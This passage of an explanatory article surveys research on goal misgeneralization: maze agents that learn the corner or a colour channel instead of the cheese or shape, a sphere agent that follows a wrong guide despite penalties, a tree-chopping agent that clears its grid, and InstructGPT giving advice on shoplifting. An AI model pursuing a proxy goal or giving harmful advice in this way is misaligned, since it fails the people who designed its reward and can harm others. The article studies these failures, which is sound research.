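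The kind of distinguishing level also matters. In another test of the corner task, the rare levels placed the cheese only within a region around the corner. Domain randomization did poorly regardless of the region's size, while the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. But when the researchers moved the cheese to each free square of one maze, some agents trained with these methods still failed to collect it at isolated positions.

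### When the regret estimate is wrong

In the keys and chests task, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when ACCEL used the realistic estimate. The two levels below illustrate how this can happen, using invented numbers. In both, the agent could get a return of about 2.9 by opening three chests.

| Level | Best possible | Best so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
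| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The agent has much more to learn from the level with surplus keys. But chests are rare there, so it has never had an episode lucky enough to show what is possible, and the estimate suggests that it has little left to learn. A selector that relies on the estimate will therefore prefer the ordinary level. ACCEL then makes the problem worse by filling its store with variations on the wrong levels, which may be why it suffered more than prioritized replay.

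Regret is easier to estimate in the corner task. Once a mouse reaches the cheese by chance, the best recorded score for that maze is close to the true maximum, so every later trip to the corner instead of the cheese counts as regret.

Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that two common estimates performed poorly when a program generated levels to maximise them. It proposes a score based on how far the agent's results fall short of its critic's predictions, and reports that this works better for both generating and replaying levels. The score may have a weakness, because the critic also learns. If the critic learns to predict no reward in mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese, the shortfall disappears while the true regret stays high.

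*PACE* (2026) raises a related objection, that errors in the critic can distort the existing scores for prioritized replay and ACCEL. Instead of using regret, it scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's weights. This measures whether the agent is learning from the level, which is easier to observe than how much it has left to learn. However, the second theorem is about regret, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a method that selects levels by another measure.

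### What the designers must still supply

A regret-based selector doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance, because it searches for levels where the agent does badly, whatever the reason. In CoinRun, by contrast, researchers could move some coins because they already suspected that agents might be following the wall.

But ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to amplify when the training mix contained none and its changes could not create any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version that could move the cheese, and it learned the right goal even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels. The designers don't have to guess which coincidence the agent will rely on, but they do have to build a simulator in which that coincidence doesn't always hold, such as a maze generator that can move the cheese. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing,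 the guarantee is no use for cheese in new places, because it covers only levels that could appear in training.

The reward must also be right in the rare levels. If the designers had coded it as +1 for reaching the corner, the corner mouse would have no regret in any maze, and the selector would never single out the mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may well be wrong in such unusual cases. Designers have had the least opportunity to check the reward in these cases, and a method that selects for high regret will send the agent to them repeatedly.

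## Yellow gem or red line: which feature of the target the agent learns

Researchers could tell whether an agent was seeking the cheese or the corner by moving the cheese. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a clue by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place in each level. For the test, they replaced the line with two objects in random places, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, based on 102 runs and excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

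### Which choice is wrong?

It isn't obvious that the maze agent made a mistake. In CoinRun, the reward applied wherever the coin was, so it already covered the new levels. The maze agent had never encountered a yellow gem or a red line, and a reward for reaching a yellow line doesn't determine which of the two the agent should pursue instead.

Langosco and colleagues call going for the yellow gem a failure, which they term goal misgeneralization, only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines. If the designers wanted yellow things, the agent did as intended. If they wanted only yellow lines, the yellow gem and the red line are equally worthless. The agent could not have learned which of these the designers meant, because every target in training was both yellow and a line.

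The experiment therefore shows which description of the target this network and training method have an inductive bias towards. Later work found a less obvious answer than colour.

### Lines too thin to see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why the agent chose the gem. They first repeated the original experiment and noticed a flaw in it. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can disappear. The agent couldn't see the line in about half the levels, but it couldn't see the gem in only about 20%.

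To estimate roughly how much this flaw matters, suppose the objects disappear independently and an agent with no preference goes to whichever it can see. It would see only the gem in 40% of levels, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. If it reached each object equally often when it saw both or neither, it would get the gem 65% of the time. The observed rate is 89%, so the flaw weakens the result but does not fully explain it.

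Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler five-by-five maze whose objects had pure colours and stayed visible. It had no dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the training levels.

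Each agent was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. A competent agent needed about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so long episodes showed that an agent had lost skill. An agent that pursued only one of the objects still stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time. Choosing an object in 80% of levels therefore counts as a full preference for it.

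### One colour channel is enough

The agent receives its picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
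| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

A yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, but the network needs to detect it in only one of them to succeed in training. If the agent relies on the green channel, it can't detect a red line at all, so it goes to the yellow gem instead, which looks like a preference for colour. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent detects both but goes to the line, because in the green channel the line looks exactly like the training target. This looks like a preference for shape. An agent that relies on the red channel goes to the red line in the first test and the yellow gem in the second.

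The results broadly fit this account. Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Some agents got lost when the line was blue, as one would expect if they couldn't see it.

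If the choice of channel were arbitrary, about as many agents should have relied on red as on green, and the red line should have attracted more agents than it did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textured backgrounds caused the difference, because their colours are spread unevenly over the channels and may make a target easier to see in one of them. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results with red and green lines were much more alike.

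These agents also chose between a red line and a green line, so shape could not affect the choice. The agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the channel account predicts. Their choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choice between gem and red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

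That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. They expected no split this time, but when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each. The researchers have no explanation for this. Agents trained this way also chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they avoided the other colours, perhaps mistaking them for walls. Some may also have avoided the yellow line because it contains green, but that is a guess.

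If the designers did want lines, the channel account also affects how to classify the original behaviour. An agent that can't see the red line goes to the only target it can detect, so it hasn't chosen colour over shape. Under the stricter definition of Shah and colleagues, this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could learn to find red lines with little further training, which the experiments did not test.

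### What the random seed changed

When the test included a green line, the same training procedure with a different random seed could produce an agent that seemed to choose its target by colour instead of shape. Both kinds of agent could solve the training mazes, so their scores there would not have revealed the difference.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another performed worse than an agent moving at random when both objects were lines visible in a single channel. A researcher who trained only ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any given one of these behaviors.

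### Twenty-four objects in pairs

Brown and Young varied the target instead of the seed. They trained 298 agents, 108 of them for their main analysis, on targets that combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). For the tests, they added one colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond), which brought the number of possible objects to 24. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of these objects.

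The scores are Elo ratings, with objects in place of chess players and "neither object" included as a competitor. They predicted 89.73% of held-back preferences, excluding near-ties, in which the agent's rates of reaching the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points.

Brown and Young separated the effects of colour and shape by averaging the scores of all objects that shared a feature. Shape generally had more influence than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black had the weakest of the training colours. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, and agents trained on black targets relied on shape.

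### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young trained one agent first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. Across all agents trained in two stages, features that occurred only in the first target still scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

A likely reason is that the agent didn't need to unlearn the first stage to do well in the second. If the second-stage mazes contain no diamonds or blue objects, a leftover attraction to them doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

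The outcome differs when the targets share a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone did, while its preference for red grew stronger. Some agents' scores did not drop when the target changed, because they were already pursuing one of its features, so they had little to learn about the other. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

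### Predicting a goal from the training history

Brown and Young turned these observations into a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of targets it trained on. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

In a simplified version of the model, each feature has a value $u$, and an object's value is the sum for its colour and its shape:

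$$v = u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}}$$

When a maze contains only the target, the agent pursues it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$, where $v$ is the target's value. Training raises this probability, but the model's training objective also includes a bonus for some randomness, weighted by a constant $\tau$, so $v$ stops rising at $1/\tau$. Brown and Young fitted $\tau$ at 0.698, which gives a limit of about 1.43.

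The colour and the shape share the increase in proportion to their salience $k$, which measures how readily the network learns to value a feature:

$$\Delta u_i = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v\right)\frac{k_i}{k_{\text{colour}} + k_{\text{shape}}}$$

The fitted saliences are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If all values start at 0 and the agent trains on a red cross, the value of the red cross has to rise by 1.43. Red gets $1.43 \times 4.5/13.4 \approx 0.48$ of this and crosses get the other 0.95.

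Now suppose the agent trains on a red diamond first. Red gets a value of 0.80 and diamonds 0.63. When the target changes to a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.80 because it is red, so only 0.63 is missing. Red gains 0.21 of that and crosses gain 0.42. Diamonds keep their 0.63 because nothing in the second stage changes it.

The last three columns of the table give the model's predictions for a test with a blue cross and a red ring, which separates the target's shape from its colour. Each prediction is $e^v$ for that outcome divided by the sum of $e^v$ over all three outcomes, with $v = 0$ for reaching neither object.

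| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Blue cross first | Red ring first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 41% | 43% | 16% |

The first two agents finish training on the same target, but the first is more likely to follow its shape and the second its colour. The last two train on the same targets in opposite orders and differ in how much they value crosses. Brown and Young observed this kind of order effect in real agents only when the two targets shared a feature.

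The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, perhaps because the two look alike at 16 pixels wide. With these interactions, the model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents.

It also covers training with a distractor, a second object in the maze that is not the target. Suppose the target is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, and the untrained agent is equally likely to reach the cross, the ring or neither. Salience and interactions aside, the first training step raises the value of crosses twice as much as the value of red, and lowers the value of rings. As the agent gets better at reaching one of the objects, training raises the value of red less, because red doesn't help the agent choose between them. A distractor can thus help the agent learn which feature matters, much as a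 distinguishing level does.

### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young measured the model's error by how far its predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices, where 0 is a perfect match. In one test, they fitted the model to three quarters of the training sequences and predicted the rest. In a harder test, they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two.

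| Model | Error on unseen sequences | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No interactions between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Same probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model that considers only the last stage has a large error, which shows how much earlier training matters. The order of the stages matters much less. Ignoring it made so little difference in the first test that the difference could be due to chance, and Brown and Young acknowledge that order explains only a small part of the variation. Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices reduces the error to 0.092, the lowest any model of this type could reach. The full model achieves most of that reduction without using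 any data on those agents' behavior.

A model fitted only to agents trained without distractors also predicted the preferences of agents trained with distractors, with an error of 0.154. On the data used for fitting, the full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, excluding near-ties. On a second measure, which excludes cases where the agent reached neither object, it was correct 79.03% of the time. Its accuracy on unseen sequences is probably similar, since its error on them was barely higher than on the fitted data.

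The experiments used small mazes, one training algorithm, one network design and at most two stages of training. The model also assumes that the values of colour and shape are added together, so it would not fit an agent that pursued yellow lines but not other yellow objects or other lines.

### Colour in one set of mazes, shape in the other

The original maze agent appeared to follow colour, while Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. The experiments differ in many ways:

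| | Yellow-line agents in the simplified maze | Coloured-shape agents |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 by 5 squares, no dead ends | 8 by 8 squares, random walls |
| Agent's picture | 64 by 64 pixels | 128 by 128 pixels |
| Training targets | A yellow line, visible in two channels | Four shapes in red, blue or black |
| Test objects | Lines and gems | Six shapes in four colours |
| Random seeds | 100 for the same target | One for each training sequence |

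The two teams also used different convolutional networks, though both trained them with PPO. Brown and Young used only one seed, which is a weakness given how much the seed mattered in the other mazes. They reply that training on so many combinations of colour and shape serves a similar purpose to using several seeds. The many combinations do make the average preference for shape more credible, but they provide little evidence of how much a second agent with the same training history would differ from the first.

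Studies of image classifiers conflict on whether to expect a preference for colour or shape. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label equally well. All three relied on colour by far the most, and the preference hardly varied over ten random starts. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found a preference for shape in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When a new object matched one example in shape and another in colour, a network grouped it by shape in 68% of cases on one set of pictures and 97% on another. This preference varied greatly in strength with the random seed, although the networks classified photographs almost equally well.

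The training data probably explain part of this disagreement. Colour alone identifies few things in ordinary photographs, but Scimeca and colleagues designed their data so that it was always enough. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for shape. Their networks were about equally accurate on normal pictures but differed greatly in accuracy when the brightness was reversed, which changes the colours but not the shapes.

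A network can recognise a colour from a single pixel but needs many pixels to recognise a shape, as Feinman and Lake (2018) point out in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*. This is a reason to expect agents to rely on colour when both features identify the target equally well. Colour and shape were equally good guides in Brown and Young's mazes without distractors, but their agents mostly did not rely on colour, so ease of recognition can't be the whole explanation.

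The difference might come from the colours, the particular shapes, the network, the backgrounds or some combination of these. Neither team changed them one at a time. Training both networks on the same yellow lines and red crosses, with many seeds for each, would be informative.

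## Following the wrong guide: a wrong goal under a correct reward

In the yellow-line mazes, the reward didn't determine whether the agent should prefer a yellow gem or a red line. Shah and colleagues report a case without this ambiguity. Their agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. Its input includes its latest reward, so it can observe after each sphere whether the choice was right. When another player leads it through the wrong order, the agent keeps following despite repeated penalties.

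### How the agent learned to follow

The agent comes from *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind study that set out to produce agents that learn from others within a single episode. Each episode takes place in a new simulated landscape with at least four spheres. The correct order is a cycle, which the agent may follow in either direction but doesn't know in advance. It gets +1 for the first sphere it enters and for each correct one after that. A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the agent then continues as if that sphere were its first. With $n$ spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is

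$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

During training, a scripted bot visited the spheres in the correct order, appearing and disappearing at random times. Following the bot did not itself earn a reward, but it led the agent to the rewarded spheres. An agent trained without the bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The researchers also trained the network to predict the bot's position, because agents without this objective treated the bot as background.

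To measure how much an agent gained from the bot, they calculated

$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the bot's score, and the three $A$ values are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. An agent that ignores the bot gets a CT of about 0. An agent that follows the bot perfectly but can do nothing alone gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and one that also remembers the order after the bot leaves gets about 1.

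In a small, empty landscape, CT rose to 0.75, then towards 1, then fell back towards 0 as the agent learned to find the order by trial and error. The researchers' best agent didn't reach this last stage because its training kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85, making the tasks harder when CT was high and easier when it was low. In a test episode without the bot, this agent couldn't solve the task. The reward for the spheres was correct, but the choice of training tasks favoured reliance on the bot.

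### A guide that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues tested this agent with new partners in landscapes with five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each pairing. With the usual expert bot, the agent did about as well as the expert. With an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next, it scored far worse than a policy that acted at random. The videos of this behaviour on their website were selected at random, so it isn't rare.

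The same agent got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down. This is a capability failure, and it lowers the score much less than following the wrong guide does. According to Shah and colleagues, an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with 0 or 1 point.

The reward rule explains the difference. Suppose the spheres are called A to E and the correct order is alphabetical. In an invented episode long enough for a competent agent to reach 11 spheres, the scores would be:

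| Behaviour | Spheres reached | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the expert: A, B, C, D, E, A and so on | 11 | +11 |
| Gets stuck | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Follows the anti-expert: A, C, E, B, D, A and so on | 11 | −9 |

The stuck agent can't lose much because it hardly ever reaches a sphere. The agent that follows the anti-expert crosses the terrain, avoids the obstacles and loses a point at nearly every sphere, and it would lose more if it moved faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar argument about agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Improving that model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent's estimate of what brings reward is biased, it will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

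### What the agent copied

An earlier version of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand et al., 2022) includes a test in which the bot showed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent kept following the bot. In other tests, the bot left after showing the correct order and the agent repeated it from memory, so the agent could have ignored the switch and kept earning points.

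When the bot visited the spheres in the wrong order and then left, the agent repeated that order alone. "Do what the guide did" therefore describes its goal better than "follow the guide". It is still unclear whether the agent memorised a path across the ground or a sequence of spheres. To find out, the researchers suggest moving the spheres at the moment the bot leaves.

The agent copied faithfully. Each task had two equally rewarding directions, and in 1,000 trials every correct lap the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown. It could also succeed by following a bot whose movements were 50% noise, although it had never trained with one. The researchers wanted this fidelity, so it is hard to separate the agent's failure with a bad guide from its success with a good one.

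Bhoopchand and colleagues call the failure unsurprising, since the agent had trained only with near-perfect guides. They suggest adding guides that are noisy or have other objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone, but they did not test this. An episode with a bad guide is like a distinguishing level in the cheese mazes, and the agent's training included no such episodes.

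Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe this agent as a by-product of DeepMind's earlier work, not something built to fail. Many of their other examples were constructed deliberately, so the collection shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

The sphere agent went wrong after the researchers replaced its partner, but an agent can also cause the distribution shift itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster.

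While monsters are around, a shield is worth at least as much as an apple, because it can prevent the loss of a point and remove a monster for good. Once the monsters are gone, the shield is worth nothing. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on the shortest episodes had little experience of a grid without them.

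In the longer test, this agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields. Overall, it picked up more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained for 200 steps. The agent trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained for 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

The training rewards did distinguish apples from shields, since the agent earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield. But in 25 steps, a general preference for shields lost the agent too few points for training to remove it. The agent still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay somewhere between "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields".

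Learning continuously doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of failure. Shah and colleagues gave another agent a reward of +1 for each tree it chopped and kept training it without resetting the environment. The grid holds up to ten trees, and new ones grow faster when more are standing. The probability that a new tree appears at each step is about 0.29 when nine are left, 0.09 when one is left, and one in a million when none is left. As the agent became better at chopping, it cleared the grid and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the probability of regrowth on an empty grid to zero, the trees never came back.

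Shah and colleagues interpret this as the goal "chop as fast as possible", which worked well while the agent was too clumsy to cause a shortage. This example is less convincing than the monster grid because an agent that has never experienced a shortage may lack the skill to manage one, which would make this a capability failure.

### "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralization doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Every example had exactly two unknowns, so the computer in the examples always asked two questions before it answered. The prompt also stated that the computer should ask for any unknown values and give the result once it knew them all.

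Gopher asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns. But when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer, 8, only after the user replied "6". It hadn't merely copied the length of the examples, because it didn't always ask two questions. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question and then answering, which works as well as the intended goal whenever something is unknown.

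The researchers repeated the test with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, so one unlucky set of examples can't explain the result. Gopher's weights never changed, so it took the pattern from the prompt alone, and it could clearly do the sum. The test doesn't show how today's much stronger models would handle the same prompt.

### What the definition requires

Shah and colleagues count a failure in the new situation as goal misgeneralization when the model is capable of the intended task, does not accomplish it, and accomplishes some other task well. "Capable" again means able to learn the task quickly, through further training or just a better prompt.

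The definition from Langosco and colleagues instead requires that a policy earn low reward and that a goal explain its behaviour better than a fixed rule does. It applies only to reinforcement learning, so it can't cover Gopher. It also doesn't require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues illustrate their definition with a simple flight-booking assistant whose abilities are easy to check. The assistant gives each flight the score

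$$\theta_{\text{cost}} \cdot \text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}} \cdot \text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}} \cdot \text{night}$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest score. It learns the three weights from past choices by a customer, Alice, who dislikes stops most of all. The first three rows below show one of her past choices, and the last two are an invented new list.

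| Flight | Score with Alice's true weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with the learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Past: cost 7, non-stop, night (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

With either set of weights, the assistant picks Alice's past choice. On the new list, the learned weights lead it to pick the expensive night flight, as if she liked paying more and flying at night. This is goal misgeneralization, because the assistant is capable of the intended task and changing two numbers would fix it. If Alice also wanted to avoid long flights, no choice of weights would help, because the assistant has no information about duration. Booking a long flight would be a capability failure.

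Nobody can determine a neural network's abilities from its weights in this way, and the definition gives no number for "quickly". It's unclear whether even Shah and colleagues' own sphere agent meets the condition. It couldn't solve the task without a bot, so it might not have been able to work out the correct order after noticing that the anti-expert was wrong. The researchers list crossing the landscape and imitating others among the agent's abilities, but not finding an order by experiment. The test in which the bot switched orders halfway meets the condition better, because the agent only had to repeat what it had just done.

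The robot that failed to find objects in real homes in 2022 doesn't meet the third condition, as far as anyone can tell, because its collisions and circling don't accomplish any other recognisable task. By autumn 2026, general-purpose models found objects in simulated homes at close to a human tester's rate, and their mistakes look more purposeful. One of them walked competently to the wrong glass case and stopped there. But it had misread one set of directions, and a wrong goal, as defined, would have to explain its behaviour across many episodes.

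### When people supply the reward

In the sphere task, the reward is a rule in a program, so researchers can calculate what any behaviour would earn, even in situations that never came up in training. That calculation is harder when people judge the behaviour, as they did for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

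Shah and colleagues suspect that the training contained few harmful questions. On harmless ones, a model that aims to "give an informative answer" earns as much approval as one that pursues the intended goal, and the model may have applied that goal to questions about theft. But OpenAI had told its labellers, the people who compared answers, to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. They might therefore have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators told Shah and colleagues that labellers probably disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case remains unclear.

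In principle, this could be settled by knowing how the labellers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the feedback favoured the intended behaviour and the model generalised wrongly. The reward was misspecified if they would have preferred the advice. The same researchers expect the question to become harder to answer as systems grow more complicated, because the actual ratings are harder to analyse and it is less clear what labellers would have done in another situation.

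Disagreement among labellers causes trouble even if the counterfactual has a clear answer. Suppose 40% of them would prefer the advice to a refusal. If the majority view determines what the feedback should be, giving the advice counts as goal misgeneralization. But if training included only three such comparisons, each by a randomly chosen labeller, there is about a 35% chance that at least two favoured the advice. In that case, the model would have learned exactly what its feedback rewarded, although most labellers would prefer a refusal.

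The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. InstructGPT may be an example. Labellers could have rewarded harmful answers to some questions, and the model could then have given similar answers to questions that the same labellers would have preferred it to refuse.
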